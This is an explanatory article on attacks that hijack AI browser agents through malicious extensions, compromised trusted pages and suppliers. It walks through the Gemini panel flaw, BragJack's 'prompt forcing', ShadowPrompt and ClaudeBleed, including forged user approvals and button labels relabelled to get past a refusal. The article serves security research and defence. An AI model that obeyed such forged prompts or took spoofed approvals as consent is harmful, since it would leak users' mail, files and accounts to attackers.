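# How Browser Extensions and Compromised Suppliers Can Take Over AI Browser Agents

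## Browser extensions, AI agents and the boundaries between them

An AI browser agent is software that uses a language model to read and operate web pages for a user. It opens tabs, clicks, types and fills in forms inside the user's browser, where the user is usually signed in to email, work tools and online shops. Some agents come with the browser, such as Gemini in Chrome or the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, are extensions, which are add-on programs that the user installs. An attacker can take over an agent from another extension in the same browser, or through a company that supplies the agent's software, model or service. Both routes depend on rules about which code in a browser may read or control what, and most of these rules are older than the agents.

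### Origins, sites and processes

A browser runs code written by strangers and separates it by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, explains why the scheme is included. If the http and https versions of example.com shared an origin, an attacker who tampered with the unencrypted version on the network could use it to compromise the encrypted one.

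Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin generally may not read data that belongs to another. According to *Same Origin Policy*, published by the W3C, the web's main standards body, the aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. A page may send information to another origin, since links would not work otherwise, but it may not read the response unless the other server allows it.

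Every script in a page has the full authority of the page's origin, no matter who wrote it. Barth warns developers against granting a privilege to one resource but not to another in the same origin, because browsers do not isolate the two and code without the privilege can usually obtain it anyway. A vendor that lets its website command an agent also gives that power to any code that runs on the site.

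The same-origin policy is enforced by software, which has bugs. Chrome's developers counted between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable bugs in page-rendering components in each of five successive releases. Chromium's *Site Isolation* assumes that a determined attacker will compromise a renderer process, the program that draws a page and runs its scripts. (Chromium is the open-source project on which Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera are built.) Site isolation limits the damage by putting pages from different sites into different renderer processes, each inside a sandbox that blocks direct access to files and devices. A "site" is the scheme plus the registered domain, which is broader than an origin, so two subdomains of one company's domain can share a process. Chrome turned on site isolation for all sites on desktop computers in version 67, and since version 92 it has also isolated extensions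 from each other.

The browser process sits above the renderers. It manages windows, files and network traffic and relays messages between the other parts. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* describes how the browser process checks each renderer's requests against its own record of which site that renderer holds. A hijacked renderer can still send forged messages and impersonate an extension's script running in the same page, but it should not be able to falsify the sender's address that the browser process attaches.

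These layers can be ranked by how much they can access. A web page can access its own origin, and an extension can access the pages its user granted it. The browser process can access every tab, cookie and setting, and the operating system beneath it controls the files, the camera and the other programs. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a security-focused browser, calls the limit on extensions a core tenet of the browser's threat model. It says an extension that could control the browser would create a severe security problem.

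### Inside an extension

An extension is a package of web code that includes a manifest, a file listing the permissions the extension needs. Google's Chrome for Developers documentation distinguishes permissions for particular browser functions from host permissions, which name the websites on which the extension may act. Many functions need both. With a host permission for a site and the matching function permission, an extension can inject scripts into the site's pages, read its cookies and watch its network requests. It can also redirect requests and rewrite response headers through declarativeNetRequest, the interface that ad blockers typically use.

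Chrome condenses these permissions into short warnings for the user. For an extension that wants access to Google's main site, it displays a line such as "Read and change your data" with the site's name. That line also covers script injection and request monitoring on the site, because Chrome shows no separate warning for a permission that adds no new access. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that a few accurate warnings help users more than many warnings do. If an update needs access beyond what the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. Chrome does not ask for agreement when an update stays within the old permissions, whatever the new code does.

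An extension's code comes in parts. A content script runs inside a web page, in that page's renderer process. Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts* explains that the script works on the Document Object Model, or DOM, the browser's live structure of the page's text, fields and buttons. Chrome runs the script in an "isolated world", which keeps its variables separate from the page's, but the script and the page share the same DOM. The background script runs apart from any page, under the extension's own origin, and can call powerful functions that Chrome doesn't let content scripts use. An extension may also have its own pages, such as a side panel.

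The browser process carries messages between these parts. Chrome for Developers' *Message passing* tells developers to assume that an attacker might have crafted any message from a content script, and to limit the privileged actions that such a message can trigger. An extension can also receive messages from other extensions and from pages on websites listed in its manifest. Through native messaging, it can exchange messages with programs on the computer that are registered to do so.

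### What an extension may already do, and where it stops

On a site it has permission to access, an extension can do most of what the user can do and some things the user cannot. It can read passwords, change text, press buttons and remove the headers a site uses to request extra protection from the browser. It can also add a script that runs as the page's own code. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* classes all of this as intended behaviour, because extensions have more privileges than the pages they run on and some need them to work, as password managers need access to passwords.

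In *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025) analysed the Chrome Web Store and found thousands of extensions with enough permissions to copy a password out of an outgoing request, though most of them presumably never do.

Chrome limits extensions' access to everything other than websites. An extension can open and close Chrome's settings pages but ordinarily isn't allowed to read or change them. It can read files on the disk only if the user turns on file access for that extension or shares the files with it. It can start or contact other programs only through approved routes, such as native messaging. Even the debugger permission, which lets an extension automate any website, should not let it change browser settings, install other extensions or run code outside the sandbox.

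An extension also cannot send commands to another extension unless the other is set up to receive them. But two extensions with access to the same page share its DOM, and Chromium describes the isolated world as a soft boundary that only slightly protects an extension from the page and from other extensions there. So an extension with no direct channel to an agent may still be able to alter a page from which the agent accepts commands. This rarely mattered much for ordinary extensions because few of them accepted open-ended commands from any source.

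### Two ways to build an agent

A built-in assistant is part of the browser. Chrome's Gemini panel loads the Gemini web app, which anyone can also open in a tab. In a tab, the app has the powers of a web page, but according to Unit 42, Chrome connects the panel's copy to functions that can read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone. Extensions are allowed to alter the app in a tab but should not be able to alter it in the panel. Unit 42 found in 2025 that they could, and Google fixed the flaw in January 2026.

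Comet looks similar from the outside. AI Agent Index's *Comet* describes a sidebar that shows the agent's actions and takes the user's instructions. It also lists support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, including programs on the user's computer. Comet is closed source, so outsiders have to infer much of its internal design from its behaviour.

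An agent extension gets its powers through the browser's permission system. Claude in Chrome can view the current page, type, click links, move between pages and fill out forms using the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026). It needs Anthropic's separate desktop application to work with files on the computer. It sees pages by taking screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and anything visible there becomes part of the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. By default, it acts without asking for approval when an automated check rates the action as lower-risk.

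*Site Isolation is Dead*, a 2026 conference paper by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examined nine agent products and found that agent extensions typically consist of a task panel, a background script and content scripts. Extension agents and built-in agents can overlap. BrowserOS, an open-source browser in the sample, implements its built-in agent as an extension that comes with the browser.

Their example of normal use is a good one to follow through the machinery. The user has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and tells the agent to send an email summarising the article. In an agent extension, the work goes roughly like this:

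1. The user types the instruction into the task panel. The panel sends it as a message to the background script, and the browser process carries the message and records where it came from.
2. The background script builds a query from the instruction and sends it over the internet to the language model, which normally runs on a provider's servers.
3. The model's reply specifies an action: read the article. The background script has the content script in the article's tab collect the text, and the text comes back as another message.
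4. The background script sends the text to the model, and the model returns a draft email.
5. In the Gmail tab, the agent opens a new message, fills in the recipient, subject and body, and presses the send button. Gmail receives a request from a browser in which the user is signed in, and sends the email.
6. The panel displays the result.

A built-in assistant can do the same job with different parts. The vendor's page in the panel takes the instruction, and browser functions attached to that page do the reading and clicking.

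No step here breaks a browser rule. The extension has permission for both sites, and the user wanted the email. But text has moved from one origin to another through a third company's servers, which the news site could not have done on its own. If the two tabs were swapped, the same steps would copy a private email into a comment under a news article.

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team, accepts that agents must work across sites. If an attacker compromises an agent that has no further restrictions, Parker writes, the result is effectively a site isolation bypass. Ad blockers and password managers also run on nearly every site, so Lee and colleagues overstate the difference between agents and ordinary extensions when they describe the latter as typically confined to a single origin. A better distinction is that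 an ad blocker does one fixed job wherever it runs, while an agent does whatever its instructions call for.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, named this kind of weakness and illustrated it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not change. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

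University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, attribute the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write to the user's directory on the user's behalf and to the billing file on the system's. The access check did not establish which authority the compiler was using, so nobody had to break into anything. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate powers gets it to use them on their behalf.

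Lee and colleagues apply the term to browser agents, and it fits closely. The agent has the user's logins and access to many sites, and sometimes to files. When it presses "send" in Gmail, every check passes because the session and the permission are real, but the checks do not cover who wrote the instruction.

### Three attackers

The people who might write that instruction differ in whether they start with a malicious web page, a malicious extension, or control of a supplier.

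The owner of a malicious web page starts with the least access. The same-origin policy confines the page's scripts, and site isolation provides a second barrier if they escape their restrictions inside the renderer. But an AI agent reads the page, which gives the attacker an opening that an ordinary browser does not.

Prompt injection exploits that opening. An attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, product review or email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's wishes. The instructions can be invisible to the user. Parker calls this indirect form, which uses third-party content, the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers. Success depends heavily on the agent. Lee and colleagues planted instructions to visit a web address and succeeded in 89% of attempts against BrowserOS and 52% against an extension called Nanobrowser, but their attempts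 failed when the task needed several actions in a row. Anthropic tested its own product with attacks from professional red-teamers and reports that, before any added safeguards, 17.6% of those that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the later Opus 5. With software that scans incoming content and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These defences rely on the request coming from the user. An attacker who can write the request does not need to hide instructions in a web page, and the classifier's comparison no longer helps because the agent's actions match the request. The model may still refuse to do something plainly harmful.

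A compromised supplier is in a much stronger position than a web page, because the user has already accepted the source of the malicious code or command. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2024 attack on a popular JavaScript library that put malicious code into more than 100,000 websites. An agent also depends on the developer who can update its extension, the company that hosts the page that commands it, and the model provider that returns the text that becomes its next action. Whoever controls one of these suppliers may not have to cross any browser boundary. The defences that Lee and colleagues propose assume that the task panel and background script are trustworthy, and their work explicitly excludes the compromise of those components.

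The malicious extension falls between the two. The user has installed it and granted it some access, perhaps to a single site. Google's engineers worried about both malicious and "benign-but-buggy" extensions when they designed Chrome's extension system, according to Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009). Taking over an agent extension can involve both kinds, with the malicious extension exploiting a flaw in the benign one.

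A malicious extension can gain new powers by taking over an AI agent. An extension that started with access to one website can end up with the user's email, or with files, the microphone or programs on the computer if the agent can reach them. A host permission doesn't give access to files, the microphone or programs, so obtaining them through an agent is privilege escalation, meaning that the extension gains powers that neither the browser nor the operating system granted it. A common objection is that anyone who has installed a malicious extension has already lost, and Unit 42 acknowledges that extension attacks often attract little interest for roughly this reason. The objection has some force when the extension can already read and change every site and the agent can only click and type on websites, because the agent then adds more convenience than power.

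## Taking over the web page that commands a built-in assistant

The simplest way for an extension to use someone's AI assistant is to type into its chat box. Eshed (2025) announced a demonstration of this for LayerX, a browser security company, on 31 July 2025 in *ChatGPT, GenAI Tools Open to ‘Man in the Prompt’ Browser Attack*. The chat box is usually an ordinary part of the page's DOM, so an extension that can run scripts in the page can read what the user writes, submit something else and read the reply. According to SecurityWeek, LayerX tested the method against ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek.

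LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes the ChatGPT version. The attacker's server sends a question to the extension. The extension opens ChatGPT in a background tab, asks the question from the user's account and copies the answer to an outside log. Then it deletes the chat so the user won't find it in their history.

A second demonstration used Gemini in Google Workspace, Google's suite of office tools. Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications have a Gemini side panel that can draw on the user's emails, contacts, meeting summaries and documents, including files that colleagues have shared. LayerX's extension could send queries to the panel even after the user had closed it. An extension with access only to Gmail could presumably query the panel about a Google Drive document that the extension had no permission to open. LayerX reported the problem to Google.

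LayerX understates what the user has to agree to when it says that its extension needed no special permissions, and that tools which score extensions by their permissions would therefore miss it. LayerX specifies an extension "with scripting access to the DOM", which Chrome allows only on sites that the extension declares or the user grants. So even an extension that requests no browser functions needs access to ChatGPT's site, which Chrome mentions in its installation warning. LayerX's better point is that such a request looks ordinary, because the Chrome Web Store has seemingly legitimate extensions that read, store and write prompts, such as Prompt Archer, Prompt Manager and PromptFolder.

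An extension may change any page it has permission for, and the Workspace panel is part of the Gmail page, so none of this breaks a browser rule. Chrome's own Gemini panel looks much the same but belongs to the browser, so an extension that could change it would be crossing a boundary that Chrome is supposed to enforce.

### The same page in a tab and in a panel

Chrome's panel loads the same Gemini web app that people can open in a tab at gemini.google.com. Unit 42 says an extension can trivially change the app in a tab, and sees nothing wrong with this because the injected code gains no special privileges. The code can read the user's Gemini conversations and use their Gemini account, but it can't browse the disk.

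The panel's copy had the same address, but it also had the extra powers that Chrome reserves for the panel. Unit 42 found that an extension could change this copy as well, through declarativeNetRequest. An extension uses this interface to give Chrome a list of rules, and Chrome itself applies them to matching network requests. A typical ad blocker's rule cancels requests to an advertising server. Other rules can replace one file with another or remove headers.

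In outline, the attack went like this:

1. The user installed an extension with permission to alter traffic for the Gemini site, and the extension gave Chrome its rules.
2. The user opened the Gemini panel, and Chrome requested the web app from Google's servers.
3. Chrome applied the extension's rules to that traffic, just as it would have done for a tab.
4. The altered traffic brought the attacker's JavaScript into the panel, where it ran with the full authority of Google's page.
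5. The attacker's code called the browser functions that Chrome had reserved for Gemini.

The panel was a confused deputy, since it had legitimate access to files and the camera and used that access for an extension that had none. A check on the page's origin would not have stopped the attack, because the extension's code was running in a page from gemini.google.com. The extension didn't have to escape a sandbox or take over a renderer process.

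GCVE's *CVE-2026-0628* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes the problem to "insufficient policy enforcement in WebView tag". A WebView displays a web page inside another program or page. The entry also classifies the flaw as missing authorization, meaning that software performs an action without checking whether the requester is allowed to request it. The extension was allowed to alter gemini.google.com in a tab, but Chrome failed to treat the panel as a different case.

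Chrome's design made this mistake easy to make. Building the panel from the web app presumably saved Google from maintaining two versions of Gemini, but it gave a privileged part of the browser a public web address. Chrome organises extension permissions by web address, so a rule for a site applies wherever the browser loads that site, unless someone adds an exception.

### What the panel gave away, and how Google responded

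Unit 42 showed Google that its extension could start the camera and microphone without asking for the user's consent. The extension could also read local files and directories, and take screenshots of tabs showing any site that uses HTTPS, as most now do. It could fill the panel with phishing content, such as a fake password request. Extensions can already put a fake login form on a web page they are allowed to change, but users have more reason to trust a panel that is part of the browser.

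The attacker's code called the browser functions itself, so the attack didn't depend on a mistake by the language model, and training Gemini to refuse harmful requests could not have stopped it. The Gemini flaw was an older kind of browser flaw, which Unit 42 says returns when developers add a complex component with high privileges. Unit 42 distinguishes such flaws from new risks, which come from an assistant that acts on what it reads.

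Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google reproduced it. Google released a fix 74 days later, on 5 January 2026, in Chrome version 143.0.7499.192. The flaw became public the next day as CVE-2026-0628, its number in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Chromium's developers rated its severity High, even though the attacker first needed a malicious extension in the victim's browser. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 8.8 out of 10. On 8 January, CISA rated its technical impact "total" and its exploitation "none". Security researcher Gal Weizman described the attack publicly in March 2026 under the name GlicJack.

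### BragJack: the same idea in five products

Weizman then looked for similar designs in other products. In September 2026, Weizman's employer, Forever Security, published attacks on five products under the name BragJack. One used the Chrome flaw that Google had already fixed. The others targeted Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon (Opera's AI browser) and Claude in Chrome.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports Forever Security's explanation of what the products have in common. Each has a "body" in the browser, which can see the screen and take actions, and a "brain" on the company's servers, which sends the body commands through one trusted page. That page is perplexity.ai for Comet and gemini.google.com for Chrome. Browsers are meant to stop extensions from commanding the body directly, but extensions can change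 web pages, including the trusted one.

The attacks needed permission to change web pages and to use declarativeNetRequest. Together, these permissions let the extension put its own code into the trusted page and address the agent as if the extension were the vendor. *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) compares them to the permissions people usually grant an ad blocker, so a request for them would not look unusual.

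The table summarises Forever Security's comparison, which The Hacker News published, and adds the severity scores and the status of the fixes.

| Product | What the extension could do | CVE and severity score | Bounty | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Read local files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots, leak the browser profile | CVE-2026-0628 (8.8) | $7,000 | January 2026 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files, take screenshots, leak the browser profile and the browsing history | None | $7,000 | Not confirmed |
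| Edge | Control the agent | CVE-2026-55945 (4.2) | $5,000 | July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | None | $900 | Not confirmed |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | None | $600 | Not confirmed |

What the attacker gained depended on the product. In Chrome, the extension gained access to browser functions but did not control the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, it controlled the agent but gained none of the other powers in the table. Comet had both problems, and the researchers considered it the worst case. Perplexity had built Comet around its agent and given the agent broad powers, so a hijacked agent could read any file on the computer and list the sites the user had visited.

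Control of the agent is a single entry in the table, but it covers anything the agent can do in the user's signed-in accounts. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that Forever Security made an agent summarise a user's emails and send the summary out. An attacker who wants someone's correspondence may get more from controlling the agent than from accessing the camera.

Unlike the other four, Claude in Chrome is an agent extension, so its powers come from Chrome's permission system. The attack still went through a trusted page, claude.ai. Reporting on a different flaw in Claude's extension, The Hacker News warns that any extension able to change claude.ai could forge a task. That task would run without an approval prompt if the user had chosen "Act without asking".

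The evidence is strongest for Chrome, where Google reproduced the attack and CISA assessed it. Microsoft accepted the Edge finding, which became CVE-2026-55945, and fixed the flaw in version 150.0.4078.48 on 2 July 2026. For Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, The Hacker News relies on Forever Security's own account. Trent writes that Google and Microsoft issued patches and that the other vendors paid bounties. A bounty suggests that a vendor took a report seriously, but doesn't show that it fixed the flaw. Without a CVE, users also have no standard record of the affected versions.

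These bounties are a poor guide to severity. Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have the same capabilities in the table, but Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic. The differences probably reflect each company's reward policy more than severity. Forever Security gives its total as about $20,000, and the individual payments add up to $20,500.

All five attacks were demonstrations, and The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used them against real victims. Each one works only if the attacker's extension is already running in the victim's browser.

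### Does the user have to click anything?

Published accounts of BragJack differ on whether the attack needs a click. The Hacker News writes that the extension could reach each assistant "with a single click", but the article's table lists all five attacks as needing no clicks. Loupia's article also describes the attack as working without a click.

For Chrome, Unit 42's earlier account explains most of the conflict. Its extension only needed the user to start Gemini by clicking its button in the browser window. Forever Security may be leaving this click out because people make it anyway when they use the assistant, while The Hacker News may be counting it. The same explanation could hold for the other four products, but this is a guess. Forever Security may also have found a way to open some of the assistants without the user's click.

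Whether the attack needs the user to click to open the assistant hardly matters for people who use it regularly, because a malicious extension can wait for days until they do. It matters more for people who never use the assistant in their browser. They are safe from the attack if it needs that click, but otherwise the assistant is still a way into their accounts or files.

### Prompt forcing

In the four products where Forever Security controlled the agent, after getting code into the trusted page, the attacker still had to make a language model act for them. Forever Security calls its method prompt forcing. As Weizman describes it in *ThisBash Escape*, an adversary who controls an agent's input channel submits instructions as though they came from the user, reads the agent's responses, and answers any hesitation with reassurance or a follow-up request.

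In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that at Black Hat USA 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs turned five AI browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge) against their users. Zenity did this with an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post. The victims clicked nothing, and the attack did not depend on a malicious extension. Prompt injection can therefore reach many more people than prompt forcing, which requires a foothold in each victim's browser.

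Prompt forcing gives the attacker more control over each victim than prompt injection does. Injected instructions arrive in a web page or an email, and developers can train a model to distrust instructions from those sources. A forced prompt comes through the same channel as the user's own requests, so content scanners and action classifiers such as Anthropic's offer little protection against it.

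With prompt forcing, the attacker can also see how the agent responds, then reword a request after a refusal or split a long task into short ones. Someone who plants instructions in a product review usually has to write them in advance and hope they work. Lee and colleagues' prompt injections failed when a task needed several actions in a row. An attacker who controls the input channel could ask for each action separately, after checking that the last one had worked, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

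The model can still refuse, but many harmful requests look harmless when they seem to come from the user. People ask assistants to summarise their mail and send the summary to someone, and the model can't tell from the wording that the recipient is a thief. In a later demonstration against Claude's desktop software, Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package but went ahead after Weizman's code, posing as the user, reassured it and clicked the approval buttons on the web page.

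This single demonstration, with four handwritten prompts, shows that prompt forcing can work but gives no success rate. That is too little evidence for Weizman's claim that the result again proved the method's robustness. Both Anthropic and Lee et al. have measured how often particular prompt injections succeed. Similar tests of prompt forcing would have to count how many attempts the attacker needed, since the method lets them keep trying.

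In BragJack, changing network traffic helped get the attacker's code into the trusted page, where the code then carried out prompt forcing. Trent combines these two steps by describing prompt forcing as intercepting and redirecting network traffic. A vendor that blocks the first step closes one route, but prompt forcing still works through any other route to the agent's input. LayerX's extension had already used one of these in 2025, when it wrote to ChatGPT as the user and read the replies. LayerX called this prompt injection, although the instructions were not hidden in content that the chatbot had to read.

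### What does hijacking an agent add?

A malicious extension with access to every website can already read the user's mail without an AI agent, so a sceptic could say that BragJack proves less than it seems to. According to Unit 42, such an extension can watch a Gmail or Notion page for changes, intercept a page's network requests before they leave the browser, or send the browser's traffic through the attacker's server. With permission to use Chrome's debugging tools, it can also read responses after the browser has decrypted them. Weizman concedes that an extension can read sensitive pages and act through the user's sessions, and calls this "already a serious compromise".

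Real attackers have succeeded with ordinary methods. Microsoft describes a campaign that used AI-assistant extensions, sidebar tools that let people use models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek while they browse. The extensions collected code, internal workflows, strategic discussions and other confidential data. Users often give these tools broad access to web pages for convenience, so the attackers didn't need to take over anyone else's agent.

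For an extension with that much access, the email demonstration adds little, because a content script can already copy messages as they appear on the page. The script is faster than an agent, which may also refuse the request, and it leaves no conversation in the user's assistant. But the attacker must write code for each target site and may have to rewrite it when a site's layout changes. An agent saves them this work, because the same short instruction can succeed on sites the attacker has never seen. The agent can also sort through what it finds. LayerX points out that an attacker could ask Gemini to list all of a company's customers or summarise its calls, without extracting the individual files. Using an agent could make theft easier, but it doesn't give the extension access to anything it couldn't already reach.

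The objection is weaker for an extension with access to only a few sites. Suppose a user installs a tool for saving Gemini prompts and lets it change the Gemini site. Chrome's warning names that site, so the user may reasonably conclude that the tool can't reach their email or bank. If the tool can use the page to control an agent that works on every site, the warning understates what the tool can do. Through the agent, the extension can reach other people's messages, work documents and shopping accounts, which the user never agreed to share.

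It is less clear how little access an attacker needs in practice. The attack seems to require access only to the trusted page and any other sites that supply its code, so an extension might need very few permissions. But the published accounts compare Forever Security's extension to an ad blocker, and ad blockers usually have access to every site. A demonstration with a narrowly limited extension would be better evidence of privilege escalation across websites than one with an ad blocker's permissions.

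The clearest gain for an attacker is access to local files, which an extension normally can't read even if it has access to every website. Through the flaws in Chrome and Comet, an extension could read files that may never appear on a web page, such as a tax return or an encryption key.

The camera and microphone are a largely similar case. If a user has allowed a video-call site to use the camera, an extension that can run code in that site's pages may be able to use the same permission, but only when the user visits the site. Through the Gemini panel, the extension could start the camera without asking or waiting for a visit.

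Screenshots and browsing history fall in between. An extension with access to every site can already capture the pages the user is viewing, so screenshots mainly help an extension with narrower access. Either kind of extension can record the pages it runs on, but only from the day it is installed. Comet's agent could also list earlier visits, which an extension would normally need a separate permission to see.

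The severity scores roughly follow these differences. Chrome's flaw, scored 8.8, exposed files, the camera and the microphone, which extensions can't normally access. Edge's flaw, scored 4.2, gave control of the agent but none of those things. Edge's score looks reasonable if the attacker's extension can already read and change every site. It looks too low if the extension has access to only one site, because control of the agent could then open every account the user is signed in to.

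## Sending commands to an agent that is itself an extension

Claude in Chrome is an extension, but like the built-in assistants it takes commands from a trusted page, claude.ai. Forever Security used that page in its BragJack attack. Koi Security, LayerX and Manifold Security had described the problem in more detail in three earlier disclosures, published between March and July 2026. Each disclosure showed a way to give Claude a task that its user had not requested.

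All three attacks worked because the extension accepted any message or click that came from the right website. Code from several sources can run on one website, and the extension did not determine whose code had sent the message or made the click.

### How a website sends messages to an extension

If an extension's manifest lists a website, scripts on that site can send the extension messages using its public ID. Chrome checks the page's address against that list, then delivers the message along with the address.

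Anthropic opened such a channel so that claude.ai could introduce new users to the extension by starting sample tasks. According to Koi Security, one type of onboarding message contained a prompt, which the extension passed straight to Claude even if it wasn't one of Anthropic's samples.

The address Chrome reports is hard to fake, but it identifies the page, not who wrote the code that sent the message. The scripts running on claude.ai may include Anthropic's code, code Anthropic gets from other companies, and code an attacker has injected through a flaw in the site. They may also include code from the user's other extensions, because a developer can run a content script as the page's own code instead of in an isolated world. Browsers do not separate scripts within an origin, as Barth warned in 2011, so a message from another extension's script looks the same to the receiving extension as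 a message from Anthropic.

Checking the origin shows where a message was sent from but not who wrote it, so the extension would need further proof to authenticate the sender. The lack of such proof does little harm when a website can only request something trivial, such as the extension's version number. But Claude's extension accepted any instruction in plain English and could carry it out in the user's email.

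### ShadowPrompt: an old CAPTCHA at a trusted address

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, found that Claude's extension accepted prompts from claude.ai and all its subdomains. Koi sells software that shows companies which extensions their staff have installed. It named the finding ShadowPrompt, and The Hacker News (2026) reported it in March.

One of those subdomains hosted CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Anthropic gets its CAPTCHAs from Arkose Labs, whose code therefore ran at an Anthropic address. Yomtov found that most of Arkose's components were sound, but the server still offered an outdated version of one.

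The outdated component wrongly let any website send it text to display and treated that text as web code, so the browser would run any script the text contained. This kind of flaw, which lets an attacker's code run in somebody else's page, is called cross-site scripting.

The attack put these pieces together:

1. Someone who had Claude's extension visited the attacker's web page.
2. The page loaded the outdated CAPTCHA component in an invisible frame.
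3. The page sent the component a piece of text with a script in it, and the script ran at the claude.ai subdomain.
4. The script sent a prompt to Claude's extension.
5. The extension accepted the subdomain's address, and the prompt appeared in Claude's sidebar as a request from the user.

ShadowPrompt had by far the widest reach of the three attacks because the victim did not need a malicious extension installed. Koi put the number of Claude's users at more than 3 million, and any website they visited could have attacked them.

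In Koi's demonstration, a malicious website used Claude to steal an access token, a credential that gave the attacker lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have exported the user's conversations with Claude or sent emails in the user's name. The attacker controlled an agent that works on websites, not the browser process with its access to files and settings, so Koi overstates the result when it says the attacker "completely controls your browser". Koi describes no attacks on real victims and gives no figure for how often Claude followed the attacker's commands.

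Yomtov reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a fix that made the extension accept prompts only from claude.ai itself, not its subdomains. Yomtov checked three days later and found that the attack no longer worked.

Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension were still exposed while the outdated CAPTCHA stayed online. Yomtov told Arkose Labs about the CAPTCHA on 3 February, and Arkose blocked access to it on 19 February. A full retest on 24 February showed that both problems were fixed. Koi advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later.

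These fixes stopped ShadowPrompt and would have stopped similar attacks from other subdomains. Anthropic had shortened the list of trusted addresses to one, claude.ai, but the extension still passed along any prompt from that address because it had no way to tell which script had sent it.

### ClaudeBleed: another extension speaks from claude.ai

Two months later, LayerX used the same kind of onboarding message to attack version 1.0.69, which Anthropic had released on 22 April. LayerX wrote a small extension with a content script that ran on claude.ai as the page's own code, so it didn't need a flaw in the website. Because the script's messages came from claude.ai, they passed the strict check that Anthropic had added after ShadowPrompt.

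LayerX demonstrated four results with this attack, which became known as ClaudeBleed:

- Claude shared a file from the user's Google Drive with an outsider.
- It sent an email on the attacker's behalf.
- It took source code from a private repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work.
- It summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

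LayerX's extension could not see what Claude was doing because Claude's replies appeared in the side panel, which belongs to Claude's extension and which scripts on claude.ai cannot access. The researchers therefore repeated their commands and looked for external effects, such as a newly shared file. To obtain information, they had to make Claude send it out.

So ClaudeBleed gave the attacker less control than the prompt forcing Weizman describes, in which the attacker reads the agent's responses and adapts to them. Being unable to see the responses makes an attack slower and more likely to fail, and LayerX doesn't report how many attempts it needed. But the user might not notice the failures, and even one success could expose a confidential file.

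### Approvals that an attacker could give

Claude was supposed to ask the user before it sent an email or took another sensitive step. LayerX's extension answered in the user's place, repeatedly sending messages of agreement through the same channel as its commands until Claude went ahead. This worked even when Claude had asked for a more specific answer than a simple yes.

A useful approval has to come through a channel that only the user can reach. It also has to apply to one particular action, such as sending this text to this recipient, and expire once Claude has taken that action. The approvals that LayerX forged met neither condition, because they came through a channel that the attacker controlled and a general expression of agreement counted towards whatever Claude was waiting to do.

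LayerX describes the confirmation as "state-based, not intent-based", meaning that the system moved from "waiting" to "approved" when it received enough agreement, without establishing that anyone had agreed to that particular email. LayerX's account suggests that Claude itself was judging from the conversation whether the user had consented, which a language model can't do reliably when somebody else is writing the user's side.

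Approvals from the real user can also be too broad. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can allow a single action or always allow actions on a site. In the older version of the side panel, they can also approve a plan, which lists the websites Claude will use and what it intends to do there. Claude then works within the plan without asking about each step, though it still asks before some actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

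When a user always allows Claude to act in Gmail, the approval applies to the site, regardless of who makes the request. It could therefore cover a forged task, even though the user presumably had only their own requests in mind. Approving every action separately would be safer, but people who have to click "allow" repeatedly to book a restaurant may stop reading what they are allowing.

### Labels that an attacker could rewrite

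Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing a company's Google Drive file with someone outside the company. LayerX got around this refusal by changing the page, because Claude works out what a button does from the text around it, the page's structure and screenshots. The researchers removed words such as "private" and "password" and renamed the sharing button so that it appeared to ask for feedback. They then told Claude to click the button, and Google Drive shared the file.

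The button still did the same thing, because changing its label in the user's browser doesn't change the code the button runs. Claude's rule against sharing the file did not help, because Claude no longer recognised the action as sharing.

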